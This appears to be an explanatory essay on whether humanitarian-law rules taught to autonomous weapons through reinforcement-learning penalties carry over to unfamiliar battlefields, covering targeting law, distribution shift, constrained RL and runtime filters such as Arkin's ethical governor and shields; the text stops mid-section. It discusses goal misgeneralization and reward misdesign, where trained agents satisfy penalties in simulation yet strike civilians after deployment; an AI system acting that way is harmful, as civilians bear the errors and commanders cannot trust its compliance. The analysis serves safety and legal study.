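# Whether humanitarian-law constraints learned in training generalize to novel battlefields

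## The rules of war, the learning agent and the gap between training and use

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, limits how states and armed groups may fight. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. Engineers can try to keep such a weapon within the law by adding software that blocks unlawful actions while it operates. They can also train its control software in simulation, with penalties for breaking the rules, until it avoids unlawful actions without being blocked. This training is useful only if the weapon still follows the rules on a battlefield where the ground, the people or the enemy's methods differ from those in the simulator. Whether it does is largely an empirical question, which researchers have studied far more on robots, aircraft and software agents than on weapons.

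### The targeting rules

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. The core targeting rules are also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

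Distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)). Combatants may not be attacked once they are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or sickness (Article 41). Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

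The Protocol also requires an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian to presume that they are (Article 50(1)). A similar presumption protects objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools (Article 52(3)).

Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker could expect at the time, not on the outcome. Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

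Only some of these rules depend on things a sensor can measure, and the table divides them on that basis. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes and interprets this law, said in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, that the definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" require assessments that no quantitative formula can wholly replace.

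| Rule | What instruments can measure | What takes judgment in context |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, objects (Arts 48, 52(2)) | Shape, speed, heat or radar signature of a tank, missile or warship | Whether a bus, hotel or bridge serves the enemy's military action right now |
| Distinction, persons (Arts 41, 48, 51) | Position, movement, a visible weapon | Intent, surrender, incapacity, direct participation in hostilities |
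| Doubt (Arts 50(1), 52(3)) | A recognizer's confidence score | How much doubt should stop an attack |
| Proportionality (Art. 51(5)(b)) | People and buildings within the weapon's effects | The worth of the military advantage, and when harm is excessive |
| Precautions (Art. 57) | Age of the last target check, other weapons in range | What is feasible in the circumstances |

The ICRC's examples show how little measurable features can establish about whether a person is protected. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy does not, though a camera would record the same theft. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may also look the same in sensor readings as one about to shoulder a rifle.

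Proportionality looks easier to handle, because armed forces have put numbers on part of it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models in military decisions, uses the Non-combatant Casualty Value, a threshold for acceptable civilian harm taken from US practice. A programmer can use such a threshold directly. But proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which changes during the fighting, and the threshold limits only the harm. An attack that stays under it may still be disproportionate if it gains almost nothing.

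People still disagree about how much of this work machines may do. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, drew on a workshop of 27 legal experts and on states' submissions to United Nations talks. They found broad agreement that existing law does not prohibit people from using autonomous functions to support and carry out parts of these judgments, and equally broad agreement that such reliance has limits, partly because some rules require judgments that nobody can translate into technical indicators.

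The law also places its duties on people and states, not machines. Calling a weapon "compliant" is therefore shorthand for saying that its user could lawfully have launched the strikes it makes. The ICRC reads the law as requiring that user to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, and to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes during that period. A commander who activates a trained weapon is thus relying on a prediction about how its training will carry over to the battlefield.

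### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and where armies use them

States have no final agreed definition of autonomous weapon systems, but the working definitions are similar. The ICRC defines them as weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The
weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a generalized description such as the infrared signature of a type of vehicle. A group of governmental experts has discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In the group's negotiating draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states provisionally settled on systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a human set the target parameters beforehand.

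These definitions cover some crude devices. The ICRC's includes landmines, because the victim's presence triggers them, but not missiles that steer themselves to a target a person has already chosen.

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles are a standard example. Such targets are military objectives by nature, so their legal status rarely changes between the weapon's activation and its strike. Most of these weapons operate where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

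On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had guided its final approach, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The drones in the attack had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas to contact an operator. Operators had apparently sent the drone to the station and left it to pick the exact target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that its makers had reportedly trained it to recognize propane tanks, and that it failed to get around a building and blew up short of them. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* quotes a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who described it as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual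 reality. Ukraine is also testing target-selecting systems in Crimea.

The reconstruction comes from one side in the war. If it is right, software trained in simulation has already chosen targets among civilians. No account mentions a legal rule in the drone's training, and people picked a filling station as the destination, so the case does not show a learned legal rule failing.

No treaty yet deals specifically with weapons like this one. In November 2026, the convention's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

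### How an agent learns

An autonomous weapon does not have to use machine learning. Learned compliance becomes an issue for weapons whose behavior comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. The program, called the agent, works in steps. Each step starts from a state, which is the current situation, including where a drone is, how fast it is flying and what lies beneath it. The agent observes some of that state through its sensors and takes an action, such as turning, waiting or releasing a weapon. The situation changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designers use to express how good the result was.

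The policy is the function that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and its behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training searches for weights that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over many runs, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Training discourages civilian harm only if that harm is counted in the reward or in a separate limit imposed alongside it.

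A new policy acts more or less at random. The training algorithm runs it through many episodes and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to better results than expected become more likely. This can take millions of attempts, many of them disastrous, so designers do most of the training in a simulator. Simulation also lets the software detect every violation with certainty and penalize it. This is possible because the programmers decided which figures are civilians, whereas nobody on a real battlefield has a definitive record of who is a civilian.

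Developers usually freeze the weights when training ends, so the policy does not learn during use. There are legal reasons to do this. Under the experts' draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning", and the ICRC considers that a weapon whose functioning changes after an attack has begun would likely be indiscriminate by nature. Freezing keeps the policy identical to the one engineers tested, but the policy then cannot correct itself in new situations.

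### When use differs from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. It can raise the violation rate even when the policy stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy breaks a rule in 0.1 percent of encounters on open ground and 20 percent of encounters in crowded streets. If crowded streets make up 1 percent of training encounters and open ground the rest, the overall violation rate in training is about 0.3 percent. In a town where crowded streets make up 30 percent of encounters, the same policy's rate is about 6 percent, twenty times higher. A shift to situations absent from training is more serious, because the training record contains no violation rate for them.

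Shifts in terrain and physics include changes in light, weather, wind, buildings and sensor noise. They alter both the setting and how the machine handles it. The sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator and the physical world, is a shift of this kind. The ICRC lists time of day and weather among the conditions that can affect how a weapon's sensors and algorithms perform, and a user has to understand those effects before an attack.

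People and missions can change while the landscape stays the same. Civilians in a new region may drive the vehicles that soldiers drove in the training scenarios. In one ICRC example, a weapon built to strike enemy soldiers' repurposed utility trucks could easily be triggered by similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a civilian bus carries troops for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same throughout, but the lawful response to it changes. Better perception would not help a policy here unless it can observe some sign of the change in use.

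Opponents' tactics differ from the other two because opponents choose to change them, often to make the weapon fail. The ICRC counts hacking, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and other deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Civilians also adapt. According to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, residents of Zaporizhzhia have begun covering gas tanks with slanted plastic tarpaulins so that drone cameras will not recognize the shape.

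A real deployment may bring all of these at once, but separating them is useful because their remedies differ. Training in varied simulated weather may prepare a policy for rain, but it does little to prepare it for a bus whose status has changed or an enemy who has studied the policy's behavior.

### Two ways to make an agent comply

A runtime filter is software outside the policy that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces those that break a rule. Learned compliance is rule-following that comes from the policy itself, usually because training penalized violations or set a budget for them.

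Supporters of filters point out that engineers can write down the rules, inspect them and test them separately, so the limit does not depend on what the policy learned. A filter also applies its rules in situations the policy did not encounter in training, provided it receives correct information about them.

The argument for learned compliance is that a policy trained to follow the rules can account for them when planning. For instance, it could approach from a side with no houses instead of being blocked when it tries to fire. Training may also capture patterns too intricate to state as explicit rules, and the targeting rules involve many such patterns.

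A system can use both, with a filter checking the actions proposed by a policy already trained to be cautious. The two safeguards may not be independent, though, because if they rely on the same camera, one error can mislead both.

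## How a legal rule becomes a penalty in training

To train an agent to comply with a legal rule, a programmer first turns the rule into a numerical penalty. The simulator checks for a violation at each step, and the training algorithm penalizes the agent when there is one. Over many episodes, the policy shifts toward actions that incur fewer penalties. The treaty text specifies very little of this process, so the programmer makes most of the decisions.

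### Labeling a violation

The check has to return a value at every step of every episode. A crude version of distinction would set a cost, c, to 1 whenever a weapon strikes a figure that the scenario lists as a civilian, and to 0 otherwise. Benchmarks for safe robots work in much the same way. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes the costs in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Its navigation tasks add up yes-or-no flags for different kinds of violation, and its locomotion tasks set the cost to 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit.

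In driving simulators, the simplest safety term in the reward function is a negative number, chosen by hand, that applies if the car collides with something, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A near miss then scores the same as a careful pass. Some designers scale the penalty with the speed of the crash, or penalize the car when its time to collision gets short. The designer of a weapon would face the same choice, since a missile that lands just short of a bus incurs no penalty unless the code measures near misses.

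A label based on outcomes also departs from the law, because proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect. Such a label penalizes a lawful strike that causes a death nobody could have foreseen, and it does not penalize a reckless strike that happens to miss everyone. Averaging over many episodes partly corrects this, since reckless strikes hit people more often. A programmer could instead calculate the expected harm from what the agent could observe, but somebody would still have to decide when that harm is excessive, either by writing a formula or by asking lawyers to label cases.

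### From the label to the policy

The simplest way to use the label is to subtract it from the reward:

penalized reward = r − λc

Here r is the reward for the task, c is the cost, and λ (lambda) is the number of reward points deducted for each violation. If λ is 100, each civilian hit deducts 100 points.

The algorithm then has to work out which actions deserve the blame. To judge whether an action led to a better result than expected, many algorithms train a second network alongside the policy, the critic, which estimates the total reward still to come from each situation. Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a critic for costs. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the difference between an action's cost and the cost expected in that situation shows whether the action was more or less dangerous than usual. The algorithm combines the two comparisons:

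A = A_r − λA_c

A_r measures how much better the action was for the task than expected, and A_c measures how much larger its penalty was than expected. Training shifts the policy toward actions with a high A. The weights therefore come to reflect which observations and actions went with good totals in the simulator, and they contain no separate statement of the rule.

The penalty weight λ is hard to choose. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) notes that designers cannot calculate the right value from a desired level of safety before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports that when researchers were asked how they had designed their reward functions, all eight teams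 that described their process had used trial and error.

### The same policy in another region

An invented example shows what happens to the penalty after training. A hit on a combatant earns 10, a hit on a civilian earns −100, and holding fire earns 0. The agent sees a visual cue, perhaps a certain type of pickup truck, that means a civilian with probability p and a combatant otherwise. If it fires, and every shot hits, the expected reward is

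10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

Firing is better than holding fire when p is below 10/110, or about 9 percent. In the training region p is 2 percent, so firing is worth 7.8 points and the agent learns to fire on the cue.

The developers then freeze the policy and send the weapon to a region where p is 30 percent. Firing there would be worth −23 points, but the penalty and the label identifying civilians were part of the training software. The deployed weapon has only the policy, which still fires on the cue. Over 20 encounters, the expected number of civilian hits rises from 0.4 to 6.

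| Chance that the cue means a civilian | Value of firing, penalty −100 | Value of firing, penalty −1,000 | Expected civilian hits if the agent fires in 20 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.45 | 4.95 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 7.8 | −10.2 | 0.4 |
| 30% | −23 | −293 | 6 |

Raising the penalty to −1,000 makes the agent fire only if p is below about 1 percent, so it never fires on the cue, even in training. That policy is also safe in the new region, but in the training region it means not firing on 98 combatants in every 100 encounters. The protection still depends on the training region. If the cue had meant a civilian only 0.5 percent of the time there, the agent would have learned to fire despite the higher penalty, and it would cause the same six expected civilian hits after the move. A higher penalty gives more margin against distribution shift, as do methods that train on deliberately pessimistic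 costs (discussed with the simulation-to-reality experiments), but the policy still cannot detect that p has changed.

The agent could do better if it can observe another feature that separates civilians from combatants in both regions. Training rewards it only slightly for using such a feature. In the training region, an agent that could tell civilians from combatants perfectly would earn 9.8 points per encounter, while one that fires on every cue would earn 7.8. This gain shrinks as misleading cases become rarer in training. The agent may also learn a second feature that matches civilian status only in the simulator, which is a case of goal misgeneralization, covered in its own section below.

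### A budget in place of a price

Ray and colleagues propose to keep the task and the safety rule apart. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer chooses a limit on violations instead of a penalty:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

π is the policy, J_R is its expected total reward per episode, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. A designer might allow, say, 0.2 civilian hits per 20 encounters. This is easier to discuss with a lawyer than a penalty of 100 points, since it at least refers to events in the world.

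Most algorithms for this problem still use a penalty internally, but they adjust it automatically. They work with the Lagrangian, which combines the reward with the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two updates, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on safety in groups of agents, writes out in full. One changes the policy's weights a little in the direction that increases L. The other changes the penalty:

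new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

η is a small step size. While the average cost is over budget, λ rises and violations become more expensive. When the cost is under budget, λ falls again, though never below zero.

In the cue example, each civilian hit has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.2 hits per 20 encounters. Always firing produces 0.4 hits, twice the budget. Firing and holding fire have equal value when λ is 490, because 9.8 − 0.02 × 490 = 0. Below 490 the best policy always fires, so the cost exceeds the budget and λ rises. Above 490 the best policy never fires, so λ falls. The solution to the constrained problem is to fire on half of the cues, chosen at random. This meets the budget exactly but makes no sense as a targeting rule, because the agent would treat two identical people differently without having learned anything about either.

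The problem extends beyond the invented numbers. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains that problems that allow some risk generally have randomized solutions. At the critical penalty, the safe and unsafe actions are worth the same, so a policy that always takes the risk gets the same score as one that never does. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a patrol task to show that Lagrangian training does not in general settle on the best policy. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place, and no fixed set of weights on these goals guarantees that it learns to do so.

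They propose to keep updating λ while the agent is in use and to feed it to the policy as an extra input. That suits a robot that can count its own visits to a region. A weapon would need a reliable count of the civilians it had wrongly hit, which the simulator supplied in training but which is not available in use. The weapon would also change its behavior between strikes, which is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's view of weapons whose functioning changes after an attack has begun.

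Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the penalty weight λ tends to oscillate and overshoot, which leads to violations during training. They reduced the swings by making λ respond to how fast the cost is changing as well as to its accumulated excess over the limit. Without this remedy, the policy that developers freeze depends partly on when they stop training.

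### What the budget leaves open

A policy can stay within its budget and still have terrible episodes, because the budget limits only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of another ten. Its average is 10, well within a budget of 25, even though each of the ten bad episodes has four times that cost. In military terms, ten very bad missions would be within the budget if the other ninety were clean.

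They also measured the size of this problem by taking policies trained with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot has to reach targets among hazards, and running each for 100 episodes. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. On the easiest task, the three algorithms that did the task best had average costs of 47 to 52 against a budget of 25. Only one algorithm stayed under budget on average, with a cost of 19, but its policies barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best. The average cost in its worst tenth of episodes was still 139.

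Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes. In navigation tasks with many hazards, the robots stopped doing the task before their worst episodes came within budget. For walking and running robots with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget without ruining performance. Success seems to depend on whether the agent can reliably do well and stay safe in the same episode. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that one possible reason for the navigation failures is that the hazards lie where the task takes the robot.

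Fighters in a town are also surrounded by people the weapon must not hit, so I would expect targeting to resemble the navigation tasks more than the speed limits, though nobody has measured whether this analogy holds. The navigation results are also worrying because the violations occurred without any change of region. The layouts were new in each test, but they came from the same kind of generator as in training.

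Distinction applies to every attack, and the law gives attackers no allowance of unlawful strikes, so a designer could set d to zero. In the update above, λ can then never fall, because an average cost is never negative. The penalty keeps growing as long as the agent hits any simulated civilians, and in the example the agent stops firing once λ passes 490. A designer could also apply a limit in every state instead of to the total, an approach that *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops. This is closer to the form of the law, but it still constrains the policy only through the states it meets in training.

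### Whether a price can express a prohibition

A penalty always implies an exchange rate between hits on combatants and hits on civilians. At −100, ten hits on combatants offset one hit on a civilian, and at −1,000 it takes a hundred. The penalty also determines how much doubt about a target the agent will accept. If a successful strike adds R to the agent's reward and a civilian hit subtracts P, the agent fires whenever the chance of hitting a civilian is below R/(R + P). This formula gives the 9 percent in the example, although nobody had decided that 9 percent was an acceptable risk.

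Knox and colleagues did a similar calculation for the nine reward functions from published research on self-driving cars whose scores they could work out. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. The other two scored the parked car higher, so the researchers calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better than driving. Even under the stricter of the two, that limit was about 2,000 times their rough estimate of the crash rate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less, but the others were meant to represent driving. Some designers keep penalties low because a high one can teach an agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

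A weapon's designer could set the penalty deliberately. If lawyers settled on 1 percent as the acceptable chance of hitting a civilian, a penalty of −990 against a reward of 10 would match it. But the tolerance rises with the reward for the target. If hitting a senior commander earns 1,000 points and the penalty stays at −100, firing has a positive expected reward until the chance of hitting a civilian reaches 91 percent. The Protocol presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, and it makes no exception for valuable targets. Delaying the penalty also raises the tolerance. If the agent gets its reward at impact but the simulator counts civilian deaths 100 steps later, perhaps because a strike has cut off a town's water, the discount of 0.99 used earlier shrinks the penalty of −100 to about −37. For a reward of 10, the tolerance then rises from 9 to about 21 percent.

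*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, apart from trivial cases, no ordinary reward function ranks policies in the same way as an instruction to maximize one quantity provided another reaches a threshold. The same is true of strict priority, where one goal always comes before another. Strict priority for civilians ranks a policy that hits 3 combatants and no civilians above one that hits 20 combatants and one civilian. With 10 points per combatant and a penalty of 100 per civilian, however, the first policy scores 30 and the second scores 100. Raising the penalty to 1,000 puts the first policy ahead of the second, but a third policy that hits 150 combatants and one civilian still beats it with a score of 500.

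The best reply to this is in the same paper, which shows that for any single policy that reacts to each state in a fixed way, some reward function makes that policy the best possible one. That would be enough if training always found the best policy. It rarely does in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank flawed policies correctly.

Massiani and colleagues are more optimistic about absolute rules. They studied systems without randomness in which the controller must never enter certain failure states. If failure always follows within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller avoid failure whenever it can and still do the task as well as the rule allows. Any larger penalty also works. The size needed depends on the task reward and on the system, and it can grow exponentially with the time between failure becoming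 unavoidable and failure occurring. In their simulated satellite task, any penalty above zero worked with one reward function. Another, which also gave reward in states where the satellite could no longer avoid failing, needed a penalty of 111 against a reward of 1. They leave open whether the result holds for neural networks.

Randomness makes this harder. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived the smallest penalty that makes the best policy the one least likely to end in an unsafe state, whatever the task pays. When it exceeds the penalties already in the task, it equals

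(R_min − R_max) × D/C

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task, D is the longest expected duration of an episode, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. As the environment gets more random, C approaches zero and the required penalty grows without limit. Their agent estimated its own penalty while learning to cross a small grid with a lava square, and its estimates were larger when its moves were more likely to go wrong. A penalty that was large enough in one simulator could therefore be too small for training in a more random one. Large penalties also slowed learning.

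The main trouble with an absolute rule for a weapon is that almost every strike carries some chance of hitting a civilian. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that an infinite penalty amounts to requiring zero probability for every course of events that breaks the rule. In the example, the only policy that meets this requirement never fires on the cue. A penalty can express "never do this" when the agent can be sure of avoiding the act. Under uncertainty, it produces either a weapon that holds its fire or a tolerance for mistakes. Such a tolerance is not automatically unlawful, since human attackers also act under uncertainty and the Protocol puts no percentage on doubt. But someone should choose the tolerance openly, and a penalty chosen in one region will not keep the frozen policy within that tolerance in another.

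Ray and colleagues conjecture that a cost function may carry over to new tasks better than a reward function does. Their example is a rule against striking a human, which applies whatever a robot is building. This may well be right, and developers could reuse the cost function to train a new policy, but a policy that is already frozen gains nothing from it.

### Experiments with proportionality

The closest published work on training an agent with a targeting rule is a pair of studies that Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands presented at a 2026 conference on cyber warfare. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* compared two more algorithms. SARSA also fills in a table,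 but it updates each entry using the action the agent actually takes next. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, in small steps.

All three agents faced the same task. In a given state, civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage are each low, medium or high, and civilian objects are either damaged or not, which makes 54 possible states. The agent calls each state proportional or disproportional, earning 10 points if it agrees with a rule set by experts and losing 10 if it does not. In a second version, injuries include psychological harm.

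| Algorithm | Accuracy, physical harm only | Accuracy, psychological harm included | Episodes until rewards leveled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% | About 100 and 200 |
| SARSA | About 44% | About 41% | About 100 and 200 |
| PPO | 100% | 100% | About 600 and 800 |

The perfect scores show that an agent can memorize a table of 54 answers. The Q-learning test on physical harm covered 20 disproportional and 34 proportional cases, the same 54 states the agent had trained on. The SARSA and PPO study used the same set of states, so neither study tested agents on cases outside the training rules. These agents also store a separate entry for each state, so they cannot apply what they learned to a case outside the table. Maathuis acknowledges that overfitting may be a problem for PPO and suggests adding other variables and data.

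The SARSA result is hard to interpret. An agent that is right 44 percent of the time should lose 1.2 points per decision on average, yet the SARSA agent's reward settled at about +48 per episode, close to PPO's +52. Maathuis attributes the errors to too little exploration and to bias in how SARSA updates its estimates, but neither explains the high reward. At the least, the case is a reason not to treat a good reward curve as proof that an agent has learned a rule.

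The two versions are also a small example of a rule change. Including psychological harm raises the number of disproportional cases in the Q-learning study from 20 to 22, so the correct answer changed for at least two states. An agent trained only on the first version would get those states wrong. Maathuis trained the agent on the second version instead of testing the first agent on it. In both studies, the difficult part of the legal judgment is done before the agent starts, because the state already includes a rating of the military advantage as low, medium or high.

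No published experiment seems to have trained an agent with penalties for IHL violations and then tested it in a theater absent from its training, although armed forces may have done such work in secret. Two projects each cover part of this gap. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* is a benchmark that tests whether language models follow targeting law in simulated conflicts and whether they show regional bias, but it does not train them. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024) trained agents with rewards and penalties in a simple simulator, tried them in a more realistic one, and then ran them on a Milrem Themis, an uncrewed military ground vehicle, using feedback from the vehicle to adjust them. These agents were learning to respond to incidents on the vehicle, not to choose targets.

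## How a rule is enforced from outside when the weapon is used

Unlike a penalty, which applies only during training, a runtime filter checks actions for as long as the weapon operates. It sits between the policy and the machinery that steers or fires the weapon. Of the four main designs, only the ethical governor, described first, was originally developed for weapons.

### The ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built a prototype filter for armed robots. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds.

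The governor takes in the proposed action, a description of the target and a set of constraints. The robot's perception system labels each possible target, for instance as a combatant or noncombatant, and gives each label a level of certainty. People set the minimum certainty for each label before the mission. Prohibitions drawn from the laws of war apply to every mission, and changing them requires two separate authorizations. The rules of engagement, a military's own orders about when to use force, are stored separately and change with each operation.

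The software turns the incoming data into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is within the kill zone". It then makes three checks:

1. No prohibition may apply to the attack.
2. At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. Permission alone is not enough.
3. A search through the available weapons and release positions must find a combination whose expected harm is acceptable for a target of that importance.

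If any check fails, the governor cancels the lethal action, the robot continues its mission, and the operator receives a notice naming the constraint. If all three checks pass, the robot attacks with the least harmful combination the search found, which may differ from the one its controller proposed.

The third check uses a table that rates targets from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no collateral damage, a 2 justifies a low level, a 3 or 4 a medium level, and a 5 any level, including high. The designers called these values purely hypothetical, but someone would have to fill in such a table for any working version.

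The governor was demonstrated on a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it recognized. When the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor searched until it found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings. The people in the taxi might still have died, which the table allowed for a target rated 2.

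The cemetery case also shows how a legal rule changes when it is coded into software. The written rule prohibits attacks on cultural property, while the coded version prohibits attacks on any target near it. The coded version is stricter and much easier to check, but a programmer had to decide what counts as near.

In both scenarios, the simulated drone had correctly identified the enemy before the governor acted. The designers listed accurate target discrimination as a major assumption and expected it to become possible eventually. The demonstration therefore shows that software can apply such rules to correct information, but not where a real weapon would get that information.

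### Shields

A violation can become unavoidable before it happens, so a filter may have to act while everything still looks normal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built filters, which they call shields, that plan ahead in this way. They write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time.

Their running example is a 100-liter water tank that must never run dry or overflow. In their notation, where G means "always", that part of the rule is

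G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

A further rule requires the inflow valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The designer also supplies a rough model of the tank, in which an open valve adds 1 to 2 liters a second and up to 1 liter a second drains out.

Before the system runs, an algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment, which may make any move the model allows. The algorithm finds all the states from which the shield can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system within those states. In the tank example, the shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 liters if nothing drains out. A filter that checked only the current level would let the valve open at 95 liters.

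During use, the shield reads a label for the current state, such as "level above 99", along with the proposed action. It can give the policy a list of safe actions, or it can wait for the policy to propose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. The second version works with a frozen policy. Both versions interfere only when, according to the model, an action could lead to a violation. A weapon could use a shield for rules such as staying inside an assigned area, because a drone that needs ten seconds to turn has to start turning well before the boundary.

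The proof of safety covers only environments that behave as modeled. In the game, any run in which the environment does something the model excludes counts as a win for the shield. If a real valve let in 3 liters a second, opening it at 93 liters could overflow the tank even though the proof was correct. A shield therefore carries over to a new battlefield only as far as its model does. The same limit matters for the diabetes-treatment shield described in a later section. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the shield must stay on after training, since the policy may still propose unsafe actions.

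### Simplex filters

A simplex filter pairs a complex controller with a simple backup controller that engineers can verify is safe. The filter uses the machine's current state and the complex controller's command to predict whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if that command were carried out. If so, the filter lets the command through; otherwise, the backup takes over completely until the danger is gone.

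The system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground works on this principle. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, when it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The paper describes such takeovers as disruptive and often too cautious, because the aircraft stops its task whenever the backup takes control.

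The design assumes that a safe backup exists in every situation the filter allows and that the prediction leaves enough time to switch to it. For a weapon, the obvious backup is to hold fire. That protects civilians before release, but a missile already in flight will still land somewhere. Holding fire can also endanger people, as when a defensive gun stops shooting at an incoming rocket and leaves those it was protecting exposed. A designer would need a suitable backup for each stage of an attack, and some backups depend on the terrain, such as crashing a missile in an empty field.

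### Barrier-function filters

A barrier-function filter corrects a command instead of replacing it. The designer defines a safety function, h, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that the designer chooses, with α(0) = 0. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's command u_d, which is the u that minimizes ‖u − u_d‖².

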